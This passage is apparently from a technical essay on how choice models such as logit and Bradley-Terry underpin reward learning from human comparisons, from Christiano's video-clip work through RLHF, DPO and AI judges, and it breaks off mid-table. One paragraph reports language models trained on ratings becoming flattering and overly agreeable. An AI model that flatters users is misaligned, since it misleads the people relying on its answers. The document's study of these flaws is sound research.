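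Jeon, Milli and Dragan did not set out to test whether people follow the logit rule when they push a robot or scold it. The value of $\alpha$ is also likely to differ between kinds of feedback, because steering a robot arm through a task is harder than saying which of two movements looks better. Swait and Louviere had found the same problem in marketing surveys, where differences in noise can be mistaken for differences in taste. Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues (2023) compared the usual practice of assuming one value of $\alpha$ with estimating it from real data for each kind of feedback. Estimating it made the learned rewards more accurate, even when people had systematic biases that the logit rule leaves out. Assuming that people were more rational than they were gave the worst results.

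## Learning rewards from compared video clips

Demonstrations don't help when nobody can perform the task. A person can't show a simulated hopping robot how to do a backflip, but they can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns a reward function from such judgments. RLHF researchers took their formula for human choice from this paper.

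The system runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a simulated world. A person watches pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and judges which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A neural network learns a reward function that fits the answers so far, and the agent trains to maximize this reward. The network provides the reward because a person could never watch everything the agent does; people judged less than 1% of its behavior. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another.

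### Two assumptions in one formula

Write $\hat r_t$ for the reward that the network gives to step $t$ of a clip, and $R$ for the total over the clip. The choice model is

$$P(\text{clip 1 over clip 2})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},\qquad R=\sum_t \hat r_t .$$

This formula assumes the logit rule. It also assumes that a clip's value is the sum of the rewards for its steps, regardless of where the robot started or where it is heading when the clip ends.

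Christiano and colleagues write that the reward can be read as a hidden cause of people's judgments if the probability of choosing a clip depends exponentially on its summed reward. They identify this formula with the Bradley-Terry model, which came from product tests, and the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which came from laboratory psychology. They also compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. These references show where the formula came from and how to interpret it, but they are not evidence that people judge video clips this way or that rewards should be added up over time. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that a plain sum assumes people don't care when things happen in a clip, and that other choices would be reasonable.

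The team made one change to the logit rule by assuming that people have a 10% chance of answering at random, because they make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. If $P$ is the probability from the logit rule, the new probability is $0.9P+0.05$, which never rises above 95%.

The change limits how much a mistaken answer affects training. Training minimizes a loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's answer. Suppose the summed rewards of two clips differ by 10 and the annotator presses the wrong key. Under the plain logit rule, that answer adds 10 to the loss, about as much as 14 comparisons in which the network gives both clips equal probability. With the 10% term, it adds about 3. The term also widens the inferred gap in reward. If 75 of 100 people choose A over B, the gap becomes 1.25 instead of 1.10, and if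 95 choose A, it becomes infinite instead of 2.94.

### Six experiments on other parts of the system

The paper lists the 10% term among several modifications that early experiments had found helpful, and promises an analysis of them. The analysis consists of six experiments, each of which changes one part of the system:

- choosing the comparisons at random
- training one reward network instead of several
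- collecting all the comparisons at the start
- removing a penalty on large network parameters
- showing single frames instead of clips
- replacing comparisons with exact scores

None of them removes the 10% term, tries a different percentage or replaces the logistic curve, and neither do the experiments in the appendices. The early experiments may have done so, but the paper doesn't give their results.

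The team could have tested these assumptions without collecting new data. For each reward network, they set aside about 37% of the comparisons to decide how strongly to penalize large parameters. They could have used the same comparisons to check whether assuming 10% random answers predicted people's choices better than assuming 5%, or whether the probit curve predicted them better than the logit.

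The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by its contents, and the instructions in the appendix encourage this. The team asked annotators to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it.

The instructions for the hopping robot are harder to fit into the formula. Annotators were told to prefer the robot that moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker if both moved about the same distance. Tversky suspected that a rule of this kind led to his participants' circular choices between gambles. Suppose that distances less than 5 cm apart count as about the same. Robot A stays in place but jumps highest, B moves 4 cm to the right and jumps less high, and C moves 8 cm to the right and stays low. An annotator who follows the instructions will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No reward function can make each of these choices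 more likely than its opposite. The paper doesn't report whether such cycles occurred, but they were probably rare or did little harm, since the system did well on this task.

### Earlier systems used other rules

The work that Christiano and colleagues built on did not settle on the logit rule. They closely followed the way of asking questions in a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. There, an expert sees two short runs from the same starting point and chooses the one closer to a target behavior. If the runs lie at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the target, the assumed probability of choosing the first is

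$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2-d_1}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is the probit rule. Wilson and colleagues explain that this lets the expert make mistakes when the runs are hard to tell apart. That would be just as good a reason for the logit rule.

Christiano's team credits its basic approach to two papers by Riad Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014. The first, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), was motivated by the problem of training swarms of robots, for which an expert can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the right behavior. Instead, the expert compares each robot's latest run with the best one so far. The system scores runs by a weighted sum of features. It looks for small weights that put the run the expert preferred ahead by at least one point in each comparison, with a penalty for each comparison where they miss that margin. A couple of dozen comparisons were enough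 to learn a competent policy in two simulated tasks. The method never specifies how likely the expert is to choose either run, so it has no choice model in the usual sense.

The group added one in *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. They observed that researchers usually assumed either normal noise or the Luce-Shepard rule, and proposed a straight line instead. If $z$ is the true difference in value between two runs, the expert chooses the first with probability

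$$\frac12+\frac{z}{2\delta}\quad\text{when } |z|<\delta,$$

and never makes a mistake when the difference is larger than $\delta$. They preferred this rule because it made the calculations easier and because $\delta$ has the same units as value.

Under Akrour's line, people make no mistakes on easy comparisons, while under Christiano's 10% term they still make mistakes 5% of the time, however large the gap. A few hundred easy comparisons with known answers would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

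### What simulated annotators can test

Wilson and colleagues tested their system with an automated expert, which was given the target behavior and drew its answers at random from the same type of model that the system assumed. Such a test can show whether the system recovers the target, how many questions it needs and which way of choosing questions works best, but not whether people follow the probit rule, because an expert programmed to follow Akrour's straight line would have confirmed that line just as well.

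The assumed choice rule also affects which questions people are asked. One of Wilson's methods looks for the pair of runs whose comparison should change the system's beliefs the most. *CRED* (2026), a method for learning rewards from compared trajectories, also varies the simulated environment to find more informative pairs. Both use the assumed probability of each answer to calculate a question's value, so a wrong choice model can lead to poor questions as well as wrong conclusions.

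Christiano and colleagues recognized the problem with simulated feedback, writing that it was unclear whether Wilson's method could work with real people. But they used simulated answers in all six experiments on the parts of their own system. Their automated annotator always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so its choices lacked the assumed noise but exactly fit the assumption that choices depend on summed rewards. The results suggest that the method can work with an annotator who is more consistent than the formula predicts, but they provide no evidence that people add up rewards.

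The main experiments used people. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained with simulated ones. These results show that the whole system can work with real annotators. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because each human result came from a single run and the team didn't try any other formula on the same answers.

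The racing game Enduro gives a reason to doubt the summing assumption. Its score rises when the player passes another car, but human annotators also tended to reward progress toward passing one. The agent trained on their preferences beat an agent trained on the real score with a similar algorithm. The annotators seem to have cared about where a clip was leading as well as what had happened in it.

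### A delivery van and 1,812 preferences

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. It illustrates the problem with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only bad event in either clip, so the summed-reward model favors the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the second.

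They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\left[R+V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that an agent could still earn from a given position. Suppose each step costs 1 and two robots both start five steps from their goal. One takes two steps toward it and the other takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2. The first robot ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away, with a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$.

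The regret model keeps the logit rule but replaces the summed reward with negative regret. It therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, while the summed-reward model predicts 50%. A more general version scores decisions by their expected results, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game with a known reward. Players steered a delivery van around a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

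Of the 143 participants, 58 did too poorly on a test of whether they understood the game. Another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Knox and colleagues removed both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. They then measured how well each model predicted answers kept out of the fitting:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
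|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start, sum and end weighted separately | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted people's answers well, partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. They also counted an answer of "same" as half a vote for each clip, and no model can do better than chance on those answers. The gap between the models might therefore be different on a more ordinary set of clips.

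The last row of the table shows that the regret model isn't quite right either. It adds the summed reward and the value of the final position, then subtracts the value of the starting position, giving all three equal weight. When Knox and colleagues fitted these weights to the data, the final position counted almost as much as the summed reward, but the starting position counted only about half as much.

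They also tested the idea behind Christiano's 10% term by letting the data determine how often people answer at random. Adding this to the models did not improve their predictions at all. However, they had already removed everyone who chose to hit a sheep, which is the kind of obvious mistake the term is meant to handle. The result is a reason to doubt that models of carefully screened annotators need the term, but it is weaker evidence about unscreened ones.

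The regret model accounted better for people's answers, and it also led to better driving when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it produced near-optimal routes more often than the other model. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal routes.

The summed-reward model did that well only after Knox and colleagues collected comparisons that included clips ending early. In the first round of data collection, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so adding $2 to the reward for every move raises both sums equally and doesn't change any predicted answer. But it turns a cost of $1 per move into a gain of $1, so the van does best by never arriving. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 on this data, while the regret model scored 0.999.

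Christiano's team had avoided this problem by replacing the endings in its tasks with penalties, but it gave a different reason for doing so. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, the ending itself gives the agent a clue about what it is supposed to do.

### When the wrong model does no harm

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems that assume people judge clips by summed reward work so well, even if people don't judge that way. The usual method fits a number to each step so that the clips' totals predict people's answers. Regret is also a total over steps, so if people judge by regret, the method will learn how much each action loses compared with the best action available. This quantity is called the optimal advantage.

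In the example of the two robots, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0, since it loses nothing. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it uses one step and adds another to the journey back. The true reward is −1 for both. An agent that treats the advantages as rewards can get a total of at most 0, and only by taking the best action every time, so it will still head straight for the goal. It may even learn faster than with the true reward, because the reward for each step immediately shows whether the move was right. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

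Comparisons of equal-length clips again leave a constant undetermined. Suppose the learned values are all too high by 1.5. A step toward the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away loses only 0.5. The agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it will do this forever instead of finishing. If the values are too low, every loop loses reward and the agent will try to finish, even when it should keep going. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for the extra steps, partly corrects the values.

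Knox and colleagues measured how often this matters in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. In 1,005 of them, treating the advantage as a reward made no difference to performance. In 73 of the other 75, whether it helped or hurt depended, as they had predicted, on whether the agent could gain by going around in a loop. They warn against concluding that the summed-reward model is safe, because an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid an ending is a serious flaw in a method that developers use to make AI systems safer.

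All the preferences in this follow-up came from simulated annotators who judged by regret, but people in the van experiment gave the starting position only half the weight that regret requires. Judgments like theirs can't generally be written as a sum over steps, so the explanation holds only approximately for them. The starting position wouldn't affect the comparison if both clips began in the same place, as they did in Wilson's method. Christiano's team gave up that requirement because its system couldn't reset the simulation to an arbitrary position, and acknowledged that doing so made people's comparisons harder to interpret.

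## Language models trained on human comparisons

When preference learning moved from video clips to text, it no longer had to assume that the value of what people judged was the sum of rewards for its parts. People judge a written answer as a whole, so a reward model can give it a single score. Researchers kept the logit rule but dropped the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues had added, so a careless choice between a very good answer and a very bad one again had a large effect on training.

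### Four projects and their reasons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a story or the best of four summaries. They fitted a reward model $r$ to these choices using

$$P(\text{answer } b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i}e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the sum runs over the four answers. Their reasons concerned the question more than the formula. People had found it hard to give answers consistent scores, and offering four options meant that annotators got more use out of reading each prompt. For the general approach they followed the 2017 paper on video clips.

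Choices among four summaries can also violate IIA, which is impossible with a single pair. Two summaries that copy the same sentence are near copies of each other, like the red and blue buses. Such pairs were probably common, because the trained system copied whole sentences 98% of the time when it summarized news articles.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to comparisons between two summaries. They credited their reward model to "learning to rank", the research on ordering search results, some of which turned clicks into comparisons. The formula therefore reached language models partly through search engineers.

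OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, extended the method from summaries to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers produced 36 comparisons. The reward model overfitted when the team treated these comparisons as separate data points, because those from the same ranking are closely related. Grouping them by prompt solved the problem. The paper refers to Stiennon's system for the formula and explains that the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other.

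In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic checked the logit rule's predicted curve against people's choices. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers trained preference models to score replies, then sorted held-out comparisons by the gap between the two replies' scores. Under the logit rule, people should choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. A preference model trained only on judgments of helpfulness matched the predicted curve very well, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

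This is the four projects' best evidence for the formula, but it is limited. Training adjusts the scores to fit the logistic curve, and a network trained with the probit curve might have matched the probit curve just as well. The check also averages over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The match got worse at high scores, and reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward high scores.

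Anthropic's researchers used the scores directly as rewards, for simplicity and because earlier work had done so, though they remarked that there was "no good reason" for this. They suspected that penalizing bad replies more heavily might work better. The logit rule, which linked scores to choices, thus also set how much one answer's advantage counted in training.

### How often annotators agree

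| Project | Task | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four | Researchers with each other: about 60%; with labelers: 38% (story continuations), 46% (summaries) | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two | Researchers with each other: 73%; with labelers: 77%; labelers with each other: 72% | 50% |
| InstructGPT | Ranking four to nine | Labelers with each other: 73%; a second group of labelers: 77% | 50% |
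| Anthropic | Better of two | Researchers with crowdworkers: about 63% | 50% |

The projects managed their annotators differently, which probably explains part of the variation. Stiennon's team trained its labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The size of this increase helps show what kind of disagreement they had. Suppose all pairs are equally hard, and every labeler and researcher independently gives the more popular answer 83% of the time. Two people will then agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and chooses at random on the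 rest, two people will still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote won't raise agreement. The observed 77% fits the first account much better, but it doesn't show whether the minority made a mistake or wanted a different kind of summary.

### Direct preference optimization

Until 2023, engineers using RLHF trained a separate reward model with the choice model, then used the reward model to train the language model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged the two steps.

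Their derivation starts from the goal of the second step. The language model is a policy $\pi$, which gives a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each answer $y$. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before this stage. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. The best policy is

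$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This exponential comes from the penalty and involves no assumption about people. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But we can rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

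The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest gives

$$P(y_1\text{ over }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\beta\left[\ln\dfrac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\dfrac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right)} .$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until this formula makes people's recorded choices as probable as possible. It requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

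The choice model is now part of the rule for training the language model, where it has a large effect. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The logit rule converts the votes into odds of 3 to 1. To fit those odds exactly, the language model must multiply its own odds of writing A instead of B by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

If only one person judged the pair, the observed share is 100%, and no finite change in the odds fits it exactly. Sun and colleagues credit Azar and others with pointing out that DPO can overfit for this reason. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Azar's alternative as replacing the logistic loss with a squared error that is smallest when the implied gap equals one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this happens when the language model has multiplied the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a larger change increases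 the error.

Rafailov and colleagues introduce Bradley-Terry as "a popular choice" and also derive a version of DPO for rankings. They don't test whether Bradley-Terry describes how annotators choose. The DPO formula is built on Bradley-Terry, but the link between reward and policy doesn't require it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points this out and substitutes a choice model that lets annotators call two answers equally good.

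### Why the data can hardly contradict the formula

Sun and colleagues note that a typical preference dataset for language models compares each answer only once, so $N$ answers produce $N/2$ comparisons. Each pair then has two scores that no other pair shares, and the gap between them can be set to match any probability between zero and one. Only the network connects one pair with another, by giving similar scores to similar text. If the model predicts badly, the cause could be the network, the amount of data or the logit rule.

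Testing transitivity requires separate judgments of all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's labelers saw enough answers, but they ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. A labeler who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, even if they would have chosen C over A in a separate comparison. Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires offering the same answers in sets of different sizes. Ziegler's team usually collected one choice from each set of four, which doesn't show how people would choose between two of those answers alone.

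Even three separate judgments are weak evidence unless they are repeated. If Bradley-Terry is exactly right, and people prefer A to B and B to C 75% of the time, then they prefer A to C 90% of the time. If a different person judges each pair, the three answers will still form a cycle 11% of the time. Finding some cycles in a dataset is therefore not evidence against the formula.

With 100 judgments for each pair, as in the example at the start, one set of three answers takes 300 judgments. Stiennon's team released about 65,000 comparisons, enough for about 216 sets. Using them all this way would have tested the formula well but made the training set very narrow. A smaller test would have been practical, since the team already gave each labeler some questions from a shared pool to check agreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted that there was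 still no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two language models, has far more data for each item. Sun and colleagues count over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models. But the items it scores are whole language models, and the votes concern different prompts. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes could change which language model came first. This shows that the leading language models were nearly tied, and a few votes could change the winner of such a close contest under any choice model.

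### What the human judgments contain

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined by hand 100 annotator disagreements from each of two datasets. Some arose because the request was ambiguous and the two answers interpreted it in different but reasonable ways. In others, annotators differed over style, such as how to organize an answer, or over whether and how the language model should refuse. Careful rereading won't resolve a difference in taste, such as when one person wants a list and another wants paragraphs.

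Some judgments may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates real preferences from answers caused by flaws in the question and from "non-attitudes", which people produce only because the task demands an answer. It suggests looking for non-attitudes by asking people the same question again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. When someone had first called one answer only slightly better, the choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better.

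Other developers have also left out close calls. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest preference, and the public version of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, excludes items with high disagreement. This makes the data cleaner but distorts the gap inferred with the logit rule. Suppose that 75 of 100 people prefer A, 45 of them strongly, and 25 prefer B, five of them strongly. Counting only the strong preferences raises A's share from 75% to 90% and doubles the inferred gap from 1.10 to 2.20. Stiennon's team found that removing low-confidence labels made its reward model less accurate.

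People can also agree with one another for the wrong reasons. Ziegler's labelers preferred the system's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that the labelers were probably looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. More votes from the same people would only make a reward model more confident in such judgments.

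Length is harder to interpret because a longer summary can include more of the original. Stiennon's largest system wrote longer summaries than people did. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate against human summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over a model trained without human feedback. Some labelers may have rewarded length for its own sake, but this analysis can't separate that from a reasonable preference for more complete summaries.

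Flattery is a clearer case. Mrinank Sharma and others at Anthropic reported in 2023 that annotators were more likely to prefer an answer if it agreed with the user's views, and that people sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too agreeable, and later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward had probably contributed.

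The logit rule has no separate term for any of these influences, so if annotators reward agreement, the reward model will treat agreement as part of an answer's value.

Chawla and colleagues recently compared a single scale with several on human choices, though not on choices between chatbot answers. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to people's decisions about whom to sacrifice when a car is out of control. The mixture was equivalent to about 2.6 equally common orderings. Since the data came from many people, the most likely explanation is that they held different moral views.

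### When a language model is the judge

Developers also use language models to compare answers, for evaluation and for producing training data. A language model can judge the same pair hundreds of times, with the answers in either order, so tests that are expensive to run with people become cheap.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven language models every possible pair from four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. They varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels, then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For the snacks in the first section, the shortfall would be 84% minus 61%, or 23 percentage points. They compared the average shortfall with what chance would produce if each item had a single score, without assuming a particular curve.

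The choices violated the requirement by more than chance in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant when the team analyzed each wording and order separately, so differences in wording and order can't fully explain them. In one case, a model preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

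The evidence for the violations is stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation, that each language model mixes several consistent orderings. On three of the four tasks, the mixture fitted to Google's Gemma 3 12B had effectively one ordering, but the model's choices still violated the requirement. None of the tasks involved judging chatbot answers, where the violations could be much larger or smaller.

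*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also from 2026, tested twelve models on choices between investments described by their average return and risk. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency, but adding an option that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The consistent rankings don't contradict the previous result, because strong stochastic transitivity also concerns the strength of preferences, and a model can rank options consistently and still violate it. The investments differed in only two numbers, which probably made consistency easier than it would be with jokes.

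Tests on written answers have mostly counted cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when they judged long answers to questions. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three. The paper also explains that some sets can't reveal a violation because, if B beats both A and C, no choice between A and C can complete a cycle.

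Part of the inconsistency comes from the order in which a judge reads the answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that order affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments on over 96% of instructions. But with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared even where swapping the answers didn't change its preference. The paper suggests this happens when the answers are similar in quality. These judges are all older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

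### Replacing the single score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does without values altogether. A network reads two answers together and estimates the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Since it doesn't give each answer its own score, it can represent cycles. Training then looks for a policy $\pi^*$ such that

$$P(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every other policy }\pi .$$

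In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium between two players who each try to produce the preferred answer.

Suppose that 40% of people rank three answers A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A and 20% rank them C-A-B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If annotators judge each pair equally often, Bradley-Terry gives B the highest score because it wins the most comparisons. A system that only maximizes this score will always produce B, although most people prefer A to B. The Nash policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C each 20% of the time. Against any of the three answers, it wins half the comparisons.

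This isn't obviously an improvement, since only 20% of people rank B last, while 40% rank A last. Nash learning describes the comparisons more accurately, but someone still has to decide what a good answer is for people who disagree. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a practical advantage, which is that data can be pooled from people whose combined preferences form a cycle.

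A general preference model, which Yifan Zhang and others proposed in 2024, keeps the logistic curve but gives each answer several numbers. In the simplest version, answer $i$ has two, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_ib_j-b_ia_j)}} .$$

If $b$ is 1 for every answer, the exponent depends only on $a_i-a_j$, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the pairs of numbers for three answers are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, the answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. The network can still process each answer separately, which takes less computation than reading every pair of answers together.

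Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers that annotators have labeled good or bad, so developers don't need pairs. Training raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones relative to a reference point, and it can weight the two kinds differently. The reference point and the weighting come from prospect theory, in which people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

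Psychologists used gambles for money to measure the difference in how people weigh gains and losses. Kawin Ethayarajh and others, who introduced KTO in 2024, acknowledged that people almost certainly judge text differently, and left open what function would describe those judgments. They also replaced the usual curve from prospect theory with a logistic one, which made training more stable. The method's success is therefore evidence that it is useful for training on answers labeled good or bad, but not that readers treat a bad answer as they would a financial loss.

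### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry with the argument mentioned in the first section, that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, this means that

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0$$

for any two answers. The logit and probit rules can both achieve this. So can an ordinary classifier that looks at each answer separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. They compared this classifier with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 experimental runs and recommend it as a more flexible alternative.

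This is a good reply to concerns about the exact shape of the noise, but a weaker one to evidence against a single scale. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing the better answer depends only on the gap in true reward and rises with that gap. Any such model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which the AI judges violated.

The proof that agreeing with annotators leads to the right order applies only if the learned model agrees with them more than 85% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the labelers who had supplied their training data, and 70% of those made by other labelers. Such models may still order most answers correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

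Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. The KL penalty doesn't remove this dependence, because the optimal policy under it weights each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy produces the best answer 67% of the time. Raising the top reward to 4 increases this to 94%, although the order of the answers stays the same.

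### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. When a program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code, developers can reward success directly and don't need a choice model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason mainly from such checks, but for more general requests its developers still used reward models based on preferences.

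AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a language model, often one that follows written instructions about what to prefer. This saves human labor, but developers who train on the AI judge's pairwise choices with Bradley-Terry or DPO still assume that the logit rule describes how the judge chooses.

In his 2026 textbook, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. Researchers still collect human judgments. *LFQA-HP-1M* is a large new dataset of preferences between long answers, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gathered 821 usable judgments from 87 people on how a chatbot should use what it remembers about them. Huang and colleagues write that leading developers use votes from sites like Chatbot Arena to evaluate and design their models.

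None of these works measures how much human comparisons contribute to a current frontier model. Human comparisons probably contribute least in mathematics and programming and more for advice, tone and refusals, where no program can check the answer. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators disagreed about style and refusals, so human comparisons probably matter most in areas where a single score is the worst fit for people's judgments.

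## How often each field checked its assumption

Researchers check choice models in at least four ways, and a wrong model can easily pass some of them. The weakest check measures how well a model fits the data used to estimate it. Hold-out validation tests the model on similar choices that the researcher set aside. A third check tests an implication of the model, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). External validation compares the model's predictions with behavior in a different setting.

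### What each check can detect

Transport researchers often report fit as

$$\rho^2=1-\frac{\ell(\hat\beta)}{\ell(0)},$$

where $\ell(\hat\beta)$ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model and $\ell(0)$ is that of a model that gives every option the same probability. Parady (2020), in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, shows a textbook model of 1,476 choices between driving and public transport. Its two log-likelihoods are −347.4 and −1,023, so $\rho^2$ is 0.66. In other words, the model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 79%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A value this high rules out a useless model, but $\rho^2$ never falls when a researcher adds another variable, even an irrelevant one.

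Hold-out validation can catch overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in the data, but how much it reveals depends on the score used. Many researchers count how often people chose the option with the highest predicted probability. Parady points out that, by this measure, a model that gives the chosen option 34% and two others 33% each scores as well as one that gives the chosen option 90%.

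A model can pass both checks and still be wrong about how people choose. Suppose a researcher fits Bradley-Terry to equal numbers of choices from the three pairs in Clithero's snack experiment:

| Pair | Share in the best-fitting model | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 73.5% | 84% |
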